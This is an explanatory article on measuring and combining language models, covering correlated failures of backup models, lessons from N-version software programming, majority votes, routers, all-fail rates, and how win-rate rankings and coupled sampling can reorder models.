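A company could do the same with two chatbots, A and B, by having both draft a reply and randomizing only when the drafts differ in an important way. Suppose that happens in 5% of conversations, and that in those, A's reply leads to harm 10% of the time and B's 6%. In the other 95%, the harm rate is 2% with either model. An ordinary trial would compare overall rates of 2.4% and 2.2%, and would need about 88,000 conversations per model for an 80% chance of a significant result. Randomizing only where the drafts differ would take about 720 per model, which the company could find among roughly 29,000 conversations.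 The smaller trial depends on recognizing which differences are important. If the company treats two drafts as equivalent because both are correct, but one is worded so confidently that users stop checking later answers, the trial will miss that harm.

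## Using two models together: backups, votes and routers

At the Stockholm hospital, the AI and a radiologist could both read the same mammogram, so the hospital didn't have to choose between them. A company can combine chatbots in a similar way. Suppose it already uses A, which fails on 6% of prompts, and wants a backup that takes over whenever A fails. It is considering B, which fails on 5%, and C, which fails on 8%.

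| Per 1,000 prompts | B as backup | C as backup |
|---|---|---|
| the backup's own failures | 50 | 80 |
| A's failures that the backup would fix | 15 | 50 |
| prompts on which both models fail | 45 | 10 |

C fails more often than B, but it is the better backup because it would leave customers without a good answer on only 10 prompts in 1,000, compared with 45 for B. The company couldn't have learned this from the failure rates, which allow an overlap of 0 to 5% for B and 0 to 6% for C. If it assumed independence and multiplied the rates, it would expect 3 joint failures per 1,000 prompts with B and about 5 with C, and would pick the wrong backup. The loss is not additive, because it arises only on prompts that both models fail.

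However, the company can choose between B and C without a full joint table. The backup will answer only the prompts that A has failed, so the company can collect 60 of those and run both candidates on them. B would fail on about 45 (75%) and C on about 10 (17%). This test set would be unfair to A if the company were choosing a replacement for it, because it leaves out the prompts that A handles correctly.

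### When nobody notices the failure

So far the company always knows when A has failed. Suppose instead that an automatic check catches a share d of A's failures and wrongly flags a share f of its correct answers, and that the backup answers every flagged prompt. If the check works equally well whether or not the backup would fail, the expected number of failures per 1,000 prompts is

- with B: 60 − 15d + 5f
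- with C: 60 − 50d + 70f.

Catching a failure helps if the backup gets the prompt right, and a false alarm hurts if the backup gets it wrong. With a check that catches 80% of failures (d) and flags 10% of correct answers (f), the company would have 48.5 failures with B and 27 with C. With a check that flags half of all prompts at random (d and f both 50%), it would have 55 with B and 70 with C, so adding C would be worse than using A alone. The overlap cancels out of the formulas when d equals f, because the company is then handing over prompts at random. C is the better backup as long as f is less than about 0.54 times d.

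Some failures are easy to catch, such as code that doesn't pass its tests. For other tasks, a company might ask another model to grade A's answers, but the grader may make the same mistakes as A. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A grader misses the failures it shares with A, so if B often fails in the same way as A, it is a poor grader of A as well as a poor backup.

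A model's agreement with itself can also help decide when to pass a question to another model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) had the cheap model GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers disagreed too much. This was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than passing on questions at random with the same budget. When Chen added enough noise to make the disagreement signal almost useless, the advantage fell to about one point.

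### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software long before language models. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes two common designs. In a recovery block, one program runs, and if its result fails a test, the system goes back and tries a different program. In N-version programming, several programs process the same input and the system uses the majority's result. Both depend on the programs rarely failing together, which engineers hoped to achieve by having different people write each one. Language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again.

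In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

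The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

The students hadn't copied each other. All the common faults the researchers had found by that stage involved programs from both universities. Four programs, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, although the angle could also be 180 degrees.

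The published counts include a real example of the choice between B and C. Program 8 failed on 323 inputs. Program 20 failed on 936, including all 323 of those. Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27, with 9,656 failures, but it shared only 36 of them with program 8. As a backup for program 8, program 20 would have fixed none of the failures, while program 22 would have fixed 89%.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. The counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 inputs per million, if any two failures spoil the vote, while a single program fails on about 700. Independence would predict about one failed vote per million, so an engineer who assumed it would expect a far safer system than the real one. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such a system may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and they noted that they had studied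 just one small application. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### Why separate work doesn't give independent failures

A mathematical explanation had appeared the year before. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the whole population of programs that people might write to a given specification. Write θ(x) for the share of those programs that would fail on input x, which measures how difficult that input is. If an engineer picks two programs at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

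joint failure rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is how often both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so on average two programs fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

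Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains that if one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. For example, landing in severe wind shear is harder for an aircraft's control software than level flight in good weather, whoever wrote the code.

The formula is an average over random pairs of programs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a particular pair can still fail on entirely different inputs, as A and B do in table 2, so someone who already has two candidates should test them together instead of relying on the average.

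The formula is exact for repeated answers from a single language model, because those answers are random draws from one population. The company could therefore ask A again when it fails, instead of using B or C as a backup. If A has a 6% chance of failing on every prompt, as in the earlier example, both tries fail 0.36% of the time, less often than with either backup. But if A has a 50% chance of failing on 12% of prompts and never fails on the rest, both tries fail 3% of the time, which is better than using B but worse than using C.

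Using different methods can change the result. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people develop in different ways, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. With difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, the joint failure rate becomes

mean of θ₁θ₂ = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

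Programs built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half of all inputs are calculations and half are text. One method fails on 10% of calculations and 2% of text, and the other does the reverse, so each fails on 6% of inputs overall. Independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.36%. Two programs built by the same method would fail together on 0.52% of inputs, but one program built by each method would fail together on only 0.20%.

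Language models don't usually fail independently. On the benchmarks Chen studied, the average correlation between two models' failures ranged from 0.25 to 0.53. Even C shares more failures with A than it would if their failures were independent (10 per 1,000 compared with about 5), but it is still a good backup because the overlap is small.

### Which language models make the same mistakes

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. Agreement on wrong answers was 60% on the leaderboard. It was 42.3% among 349 models on a harder set of questions with up to ten options, compared with 12.7% by chance.

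Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. So a company that combines the two most accurate models it can buy may get less protection than it expects.

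Identical mistakes matter most when a system uses disagreement to detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two programs controlled parts of the wings and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. A company could likewise run two chatbots on every prompt and have a person review the cases where they disagree. If 60% of joint failures involved the same wrong answer, the person would not be asked to review those failures.

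| Per 1,000 prompts | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| same wrong answer, so nobody notices | 27 | 6 |
| disagreements for a person to review | 38 | 124 |

C prevents 21 unnoticed errors but requires 86 more reviews, largely because it often fails when A is right. It is the better partner only if preventing one unnoticed error is worth more than about four extra reviews. If the second model were a backup that ran only after A had failed, C's failures when A is right would have no effect.

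If a company has too many candidates to test them all, it can start with models that write differently. In Tieman and Markou's study, pairs whose outputs differed most in structure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest, so comparing writing structure can shorten the list of candidates but can't replace testing them on the prompts that A fails.

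### Three models and two kinds of luck

With two models, the joint table contains everything a company needs to know about passes and failures, but with three, a joint table for every pair isn't enough. Chen proves this with an example in which each model fails half the time. The table below shows two groups of such models answering yes-or-no questions of four equally common kinds. Models 1 and 2 are the same in both groups, but model 3 differs.

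| Kind of question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 in group X | Model 3 in group Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first quarter | fails | fails | correct | fails |
| second quarter | fails | correct | fails | correct |
| third quarter | correct | fails | fails | correct |
| last quarter | correct | correct | correct | fails |

In both groups, every pair of models fails together on exactly 25% of questions, as independence predicts, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But the all-fail rate is 0 in group X and 25% in group Y. With two backups and a perfect check, a company would always get a correct answer from group X but would fail on a quarter of questions with group Y.

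A majority vote reverses the ranking. In group X two models are wrong on three of the four kinds of question, so the vote fails 75% of the time. In group Y it fails only 25% of the time. For any three models that answer yes-or-no questions,

vote failure rate = sum of the three pairwise overlaps − 2 × all-fail rate.

If the pairwise overlaps stay the same, a higher all-fail rate makes a vote fail less often, because the same pairwise failures are concentrated on fewer questions. A company therefore needs to decide how it will combine models before it looks for ones that "fail together less." Similarly, in their theoretical work, Littlewood and Miller found the best way to assign development methods to versions in certain systems that need only one working version, but they found no simple rule for two-out-of-three votes.

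Voting can also raise the failure rate, as Eckhardt and Lee show for inputs where most of the population of programs fails. If 60% of programs fail on an input in the same way, a vote of three fails 64.8% of the time, and that rate approaches 100% as more programs vote. Voting is sure to help on average if no input makes more than half the programs fail, but a low average failure rate isn't enough to guarantee this.

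With language models, the more common problem is that weak models outvote a strong one, as in the test on Colombian law. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote was 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on a mix of easier benchmarks and 10 points less accurate on the harder MMLU-Pro. Votes did better when Chen used models of similar accuracy, with three different models beating three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been luck.

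### How often every model fails

A system that picks one of its models' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the all-fail rate. The most it can gain over its best single model is that model's failure rate minus the all-fail rate. This limit is 0.5 percentage points for A and B (5% − 4.5%) and 5 points for A and C (6% − 1%).

Chen measured the all-fail rate for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 problems from MATH-500, every model was wrong on 17, or 5.2%. The best single model got 83.6% right, so picking the best of the 67 answers to each problem would have added 11.2 points. Adding more models of the same sort had stopped helping on those 17 problems. Chen left out model versions built for extended reasoning, so these figures don't show the limit of what AI can do in math.

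To see whether the pairwise results could have predicted this, Chen used a standard statistical model, the Gaussian copula, which gives each AI model a hidden score on every problem and counts a low score as a failure. The scores follow a bell curve, and their correlations are set to match how often each pair fails together. The copula predicted an all-fail rate of 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. The pairwise correlations weren't fully consistent with one another, so Chen had to adjust them, and says the adjustment may exaggerate the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate, 3.0% to 8.1%, still excludes the prediction. In a simpler version of the calculation, the gap was zero for pairs of models and grew steadily as Chen added more.

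One explanation is that every model fails on a few of the problems. Such problems have little effect on pairwise correlations but dominate the all-fail rate of a large group. The answer key could also be wrong, in which case 67 correct answers would be marked as failures. In a separate test on programming problems, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. All 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 problems (7.9%). A company that finds prompts where every model fails should read them before concluding that it needs a better model.

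Multiple-choice questions hide joint failures, because in a large group some model will usually guess right. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, all 52 models failed together on none of the 130 questions. When Chen removed the answer options and gave the questions to 18 models, all of them failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results (12.7%). A panel of five models graded these answers, and the figure ranged from 3.8% to 24.1% depending on how many graders had to accept an answer.

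### What a router needs to know

A router picks a model for each prompt before any model has answered. It might send coding prompts to A and billing prompts to C. To set up such a rule, the company needs only each model's failure rate on each kind of prompt. It needs results from both models on the same prompts only to find out how much a perfect router could gain.

In practice, routers may get little of that gain. Chen tested four of them on 480 questions from several benchmarks, with a pool of 15 models. The best single model was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. A simple router trained on the wording of the questions captured 9% of the possible gain, which was indistinguishable from zero. Two more elaborate routers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, read a description of each model's strengths and chose the same top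 model every time.

This doesn't show that routing can't work, because there were so few questions to learn from. But some of the possible gain may be unachievable for any router. If a weaker model gets a question right by a lucky guess, a perfect router gets credit for choosing that model, even though nothing in the question could have shown that the guess would succeed. A backup has an advantage because it can use information from A's answer, such as a failed software test, that a router doesn't have.

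### The dispute over baselines

Chen's claim that models fail together more than twice as often as predicted depends on how the prediction is made. Jo and colleagues made the same objection to Kim and colleagues' baseline, which ignored differences in question difficulty. They also show that the unexplained correlation tends toward zero as a baseline includes more hidden traits of questions and models. The analyst has to decide which shared failures to treat as normal, and Jo and colleagues recommend justifying that decision and trying several baselines.

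They see evidence that some excess agreement comes from real shared weaknesses. On the leaderboard with hundreds of mostly open-weight models, the models formed two clusters that seemed to follow their developers and model families rather than differences in skill between subjects.

The all-fail rate avoids the dispute because it is counted directly, without a baseline. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems, whatever the cause. But the cause matters when the company decides whether to add another model. A model with different training might solve problems that the others miss because of a shared weakness, but not problems that are beyond any current model. The existing results can't distinguish these cases, so the company should run the new model on the prompts where all the others fail.

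An all-fail rate still depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose 900 of the company's 1,000 prompts are about billing and 100 are about coding. Of the 45 joint failures of A and B, 44 are on billing prompts and 1 is on a coding prompt. Of the 10 joint failures of A and C, 2 are on billing prompts and 8 are on coding prompts. If coding grows to half of all prompts, the joint failures per 1,000 become about 29 with B and 41 with C, so B replaces C as the better backup even though none of the models has changed.

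Very low joint failure rates are also hard to confirm. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 46,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tries. If two models each fail once in 10,000 prompts and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million prompts. Confirming that directly would take about 460 million prompts without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. A company that has seen no joint failures in 1,000 prompts can be 95% confident only that the joint failure rate is below about 0.3%.

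## Head-to-head rankings: when counting wins changes the order

Many rankings of chatbots use win rates instead of grading each answer separately. A judge (a person or another model) sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. This method suits open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as writing a poem. But a win rate depends on which of A's answers are compared with which of B's, so the two models' separate results aren't enough to calculate it.

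### Identical scores and no winner

Suppose three new models, again called A, B and C, answer the same three prompts, and a judge would score their answers from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each model gets one 1, one 2 and one 3, so their separate distributions are identical. But B beats A on prompts 1 and 2, C beats B on prompts 1 and 3, and A beats C on prompts 2 and 3. Whichever model a company picks, another beats it on two of the three prompts. The same pattern among three voters and three candidates is called the Condorcet paradox.

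If the company knew only the separate distributions, B's win rate against A could be anything from zero, if both models got the same score on every prompt, to two-thirds. Counting wins can even favor a model that is clearly worse. If each of A's scores rises by half a point, to 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, A first-order dominates B, so anyone whose loss depends only on the chosen model's own score should pick A. But B still wins on prompts 1 and 2.

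A leaderboard usually averages each model's win rate over all its opponents, so the order depends on which models are included. In the example, every model averages 50%. If a developer adds a copy of C, and ties count as half a win, A rises to 56% and B falls to 44%, while C and its copy stay at 50%. A moves into first place only because it beats C, which the leaderboard now includes twice.

### Passes, failures and ties

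With two models and pass-or-fail results, this conflict disappears, because the overlap cancels when B's losses are subtracted from its wins. For failure rates a and b,

wins − losses = (a − overlap) − (b − overlap) = a − b.

The model with more wins than losses is therefore always the one that fails less often. Cycles are also impossible, because if B fails less often than A, and C less often than B, then C fails less often than A.

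However, this works only if the ranking subtracts losses. B's win rate on its own is a − overlap, which in the running example is 1.5% under table 1 and 6% under table 2. That does no harm with two models, because B has more wins than A under either table. With three or more, each model has a different overlap with each opponent, and the differences can change the order. In general,

win rate = ½ × (share of prompts without a tie + wins − losses),

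where wins and losses are also shares of prompts. A model can therefore move up a ranking by tying less often, without getting any better. Counting each tie as half a win prevents this, because the score is then ½ + ½ × (wins − losses).

### Giving two models the same luck

Win rates also depend on how the tester draws random numbers, a choice that has nothing to do with the models. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that this choice can change a ranking even with unlimited data.

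A program called a sampler uses random numbers to pick each token from the probabilities a model assigns. Corvelo Benz and colleagues use a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Normally each model gets its own random numbers. In coupled generation, the tester runs both models with the same random seed, so their samplers receive the same numbers at every step.

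Given the same random numbers, two models that assign the same probabilities will pick the same token. The choices stay consistent even if the probabilities differ. For example, if one model gives "yes" a 60% chance and "no" 40%, and picks "yes", a second model that gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30% will also pick "yes" with the same random numbers.

Now suppose model 1 is right 40% of the time and model 3 is right 50% of the time on a prompt with one right and one wrong answer.

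| Chance that | Separate random numbers | Same random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| both are right | 20% | 40% |
| only model 1 is right | 20% | 0 |
| only model 3 is right | 30% | 10% |
| both are wrong | 30% | 50% |

Coupling changes how often the two models succeed or fail together, but their success rates stay at 40% and 50%, so the average difference is 10 points with or without coupling. Coupling removes some of the output noise that remains when both models get the same prompts, which reduces the variance of the difference from 0.49 to 0.09. A tester therefore needs 82% fewer samples to measure the difference equally well.

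The savings on real benchmarks depend on how similar the models are. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in computer science, coupling reduced the number of samples needed by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models, but it was often much smaller, and for very different models it was essentially zero. Among pairs of Qwen models, coupling saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of pairs on those questions, 61% of pairs on the GSM8K math problems and 32% of pairs on the HumanEval programming problems.

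Coupling is most useful to a developer comparing two versions of one model, because it requires access to the models' token probabilities, which outsiders often don't have, and in its simple form it requires both models to use the same set of tokens. When the answer can only be one of two single tokens, a tester with that access doesn't need to sample, because the model's probability for the right answer is its expected score.

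### The same three models in a different order

Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example in which coupling reverses a ranking. Three models answer two equally common prompts, and each prompt has one good and one bad answer. Model 1 gives the good answer 40% of the time on the first prompt and 100% of the time on the second. The rates are 48% and 90% for model 2, and 50% and 89% for model 3.

| | Average success rate | Win rate, separate random numbers | Win rate, same random numbers | Wins − losses, either way |
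|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70.0% | 15.5% | 5.3% | +0.75 points |
| Model 2 | 69.0% | 15.7% | 2.3% | −0.75 points |
| Model 3 | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% | 0 |

With separate random numbers, model 3 has the highest win rate and model 1 the lowest. With the same random numbers, model 1 has the highest, followed by model 3. More samples wouldn't make the two rankings agree, because these win rates are exact probabilities.

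The difference comes from lucky wins. On the first prompt, model 1 is less likely than model 3 to give a good answer, but with separate random numbers it still beats model 3 20% of the time. Each lucky win for one model is balanced by an equally likely lucky win for the other, so luck doesn't affect wins minus losses. But luck raises the win rates of models 2 and 3 by about 13 points, and model 1's by only 10. Model 1 always gets the second prompt right, so it can neither win nor lose by luck there, while models 2 and 3 sometimes beat each other by luck.

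The reversal happens in this example because ranking by win rate ignores ties and losses. Ranking by wins minus losses puts model 1 first, model 3 second and model 2 last under either method, which is also the order of their average success rates.

### Six Llama models and a broken tie

To see whether coupling matters in practice, Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared six Llama models on 500 questions that people had asked chatbots. Three had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B), and the other three were compressed versions of the 8B model, which store its parameters less precisely to save memory. Each model answered every question with ten random seeds. GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs and could declare a tie. The team ranked the models by average win rate, which, unlike the Elo ratings used in chess, doesn't depend on there being no cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats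 A).

| Average win rate | Separate random numbers | Same random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| 8B, 8-bit version | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| 8B, 4-bit version | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| 8B, another 4-bit version (AWQ) | 33.1% | 31.6% |
| 3B | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| 1B | 16.6% | 16.5% |

With separate random numbers, the 8B model and its 8-bit version tied for first place because the 0.4-point gap between them was too small for the ranking method to distinguish. With the same random numbers, the gap was 1.1 points, and only the full 8B model came first.

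This effect is much milder than the one in the theoretical example. The 8B model had the higher win rate both times, and the rest of the order didn't change. The original tie is also weak evidence that the two models were equal, because their 95% intervals (38.4–38.8% and 38.1–38.5%) barely overlapped, which is compatible with a significant difference.

Part of the change probably came from ties. When both models used the same random numbers, the 8-bit version tied 24% more often with the full model, and 11% and 15% more often with the two 4-bit versions. The win rates in the table leave out ties, so they can't show whether the 8-bit version did worse once losses are included. The results also come from one set of questions and one judge, GPT-4o, whose preferences may differ from people's.

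### Which ranking is right?

Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that when two models are sampled independently, one may appear to lead only because luck decides some of the comparisons. Their simplest case compares two copies of the same model. If the copies use separate random numbers, they sometimes give different answers, and each beats the other on some prompts. If they share the same random numbers, they always tie, which seems a better description of two identical models.

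One objection to coupled win rates is that users never see coupled answers. A customer who asks two chatbots the same question gets independently sampled answers, so chance can affect which one is better. The coupled win rate also depends on the sampler, because another sampler could use the random numbers differently and produce a different joint table from the same two models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler's consistency property may not always be appropriate and leave open how much the results depend on it.

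A tester could try to remove luck by counting each prompt as a win for the model more likely to answer it well. In the three-model example, every pair would then split the two prompts one to one and all three models would tie, so the three ways of counting wins give three different results.

For pass-or-fail results, the company gets the same order under any coupling if it ranks models by success rate or by wins minus losses. With more than two grades, wins minus losses can also change with the coupling. Suppose A's answer is equally likely to be poor or fair, and B's is equally likely to be poor or excellent. If each possible answer is a single token, B's wins exceed its losses by 25 points when the models use separate random numbers and by 33 points when they use the same ones.

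The better method depends on what the tester wants to know. Independent sampling correctly predicts how often people would prefer B if they saw one ordinary answer from each model. A coupled win rate doesn't predict anything customers will experience, but coupling is a good way to measure differences in average scores with fewer samples, or to check whether compressing a model changed its behavior.

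### Regret and cycles

Economists have studied similar comparisons in choices between gambles. In 1982, David Bell published one version of regret theory, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published another. In this theory, people care about both what they get and what they would have got from the option they turned down. Large regrets count disproportionately, so one big loss relative to the other option can outweigh two small gains.

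Regret theory and win counting are two cases of a more general rule. Write p(x, y) for the chance that the first option yields x and the second yields y, and φ(x, y) for how strongly that pair of results favors the first option. Swapping the results reverses the sign, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). A person then prefers the first option if

Σ p(x, y) φ(x, y) > 0.

In the original scores, B leads A by 1 point on two prompts and trails by 2 points on the third. The choice between them depends on how much the larger difference counts.

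| Rule | Weight of a 1-point lead | Weight of a 2-point lead | Total for B against A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count wins | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | B |
| compare averages | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | either |
| regret (one example) | 1 | 4 | 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 | A |

Counting wins produces a cycle, favoring B over A, C over B and A over C. The regret rule also produces a cycle, but with each preference reversed.

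Lanzani's *Correlation Made Simple* (2023) proves that this problem is unavoidable. The general rule follows from three of the four axioms in the bail example, adapted to joint distributions. The fourth axiom, transitivity, rules out cycles, and a person whose choices depend on the correlation between two options has to give it up.

The three models show why. The total for B against A is

φ(2, 1) + φ(3, 2) − φ(3, 1),

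and the totals for C against B and for A against C contain exactly the same terms. If the sum is positive, each model beats the previous one and the preferences form a cycle. If it is negative, they form a cycle in the other direction. The only way to avoid both is for the sum to be zero, so that

φ(3, 1) = φ(3, 2) + φ(2, 1).

The same must hold for any three scores, so φ(x, y) can be written as u(x) − u(y), where u(x) is the value of score x on its own. This is ordinary expected utility, and the comparison doesn't depend on the joint distribution, just as it didn't when one model served every prompt.

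Koch, Imai and Strzalecki kept all four axioms for counterfactual losses by treating what would have happened under the other options as part of each outcome. Lanzani's result doesn't conflict with theirs, because it concerns preferences over the prizes themselves. Lanzani's result applies to a company that ranks models by head-to-head wins, so the company's ranking may contain cycles.

### Do people care about correlation?

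Regret theory attracted economists partly because it could explain the Allais paradox, a well-known departure from expected utility. *An Axiomatic Approach to Salience Theory* (Lanzani, 2019) gives a version with two gambles. The first pays 2,500 with a 33% chance, nothing with a 1% chance, and an amount z with a 66% chance. The second pays 2,400 with a 34% chance and z with a 66% chance. Under expected utility, z shouldn't affect which gamble people choose. But people tend to choose the first gamble when z is zero and the second when z is 2,400.

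A related idea, salience theory, explains the switch by assuming that people focus most on the largest differences in payoffs. When z is zero and the gambles are independent, the largest difference is between 2,500 and nothing, which favors the first gamble. When z is 2,400, the largest difference is between nothing and 2,400, which favors the second. If an experimenter makes clear that both gambles pay z in the same cases, the largest difference is always between nothing and 2,400, and very few people switch.

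When experimenters change the correlation, they often also change how many separate lines the payoff table has, and that alone can affect choices. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, found that this change in layout largely explained the earlier results that seemed to show correlation matters. Once they controlled for it, they found no consistent effect of correlation.

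*Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026) reports experiments in which the same two economists tested directly whether correlation affects people's choices. About 900 people made more than 18,000 choices, many of them between options with the same structure as the scores of A and B. *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (Loewenfeld, 2024) describes how a wheel of fortune with equally likely fields determined the payoffs, as in this example.

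| Wheel stops at | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| option 1 | 101 | 53 | 0 |
| option 2 | 0 | 101 | 53 |

Both options pay 101, 53 or nothing with equal probability, so someone who ignores correlation has no reason to prefer either. Regret theory predicts that people will choose option 1, which has the largest winning margin, even though option 2 wins more often.

Most people showed no sensitivity to correlation. About 17% consistently chose the option that won more often, the opposite of what regret theory predicts. They did so even when the experimenters added a small bonus to every payoff of the other option, making it better in the first-order sense. The statistical analysis found no group that behaved as the theory predicts. Telling people immediately how their choice had turned out, which psychologists expect to increase the fear of regret, made no difference.

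Some of this behavior came from the way the table looked. In one version, the two options always paid the same amount, but the table listed their payoffs in different orders, so each column showed two different numbers. About 9% of people still consistently preferred the option that looked better in more columns. In another version, the columns matched and people had to work out which payoffs occurred together, and the figure was 22%.

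Not all the evidence goes against regret theory. Two earlier studies, which used each answer to construct the next question, found that most people behaved as the theory predicts. Loewenfeld points out that this method can reward people for misstating their preferences, and that a later study with online workers didn't reproduce the result. The 17% may have given large differences too little weight, or they may simply have chosen whichever option was more likely to come out ahead. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Correlation sensitivity*, registered a further experiment to distinguish these explanations.

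These choices involved small sums of money, and people may feel differently about a chatbot's answers. But if most people don't care whether the option they turned down would have done better, a company has little reason to count wins on their behalf.

### When a company should count wins

A company that will use one model for all its customers should normally compare average losses. Suppose B's answer is better than A's on 900 of 1,000 prompts, saving customers 1 cent each time, but worse on the other 100, costing them $1 each time. B has a win rate of 90%, yet switching from A to B would cost customers $100 − $9 = $91 per 1,000 prompts. The company could find this out by grading each model separately, as long as the grades reflect what mistakes cost.

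The win rate matters when people choose between the two answers. Suppose the makers of A and B sell through a website that shows customers both answers and charges 10 cents for the one they prefer. On the same 1,000 prompts, B's maker earns $90 and A's maker earns $10. How much better the preferred answer is doesn't affect their income, so the win rate is the right measure for them. It is also the right measure for a trading program that profits only if its bid is the highest. To estimate this win rate, a tester needs both models' outputs on the same prompts, generated with separate random numbers, because that is how the models will compete.

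Cycles matter in such markets as well. If three companies used the models with identical scores, each could win two-thirds of the sales against one rival and lose two-thirds to the other. The best model to offer would depend on which rival the company faced, so the company could not choose it from a single ranking.

Companies often count wins only because judges find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. The win rate is then a substitute for average quality, and a company can improve it by asking judges how much better the preferred answer is. The company should also count each tie as half a win and read the answers where the leading model lost badly.

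Rewarding people for wins also calls for care, because it can give them a reason to choose the worse option. In another of Loewenfeld's experiments, some participants chose between two gambles on behalf of others, who saw the choice and the result and then decided whether to pay a bonus. One gamble was better in the first-order sense, but the other gave the higher payoff more often. The people deciding on bonuses nearly always took the better gamble when choosing for themselves, yet they tended to reward whoever had picked the gamble that happened to win. This gave the choosers a reason to pick the worse gamble. A manager could create the same incentive by judging an engineering team on whether its model beat the alternative on each prompt.
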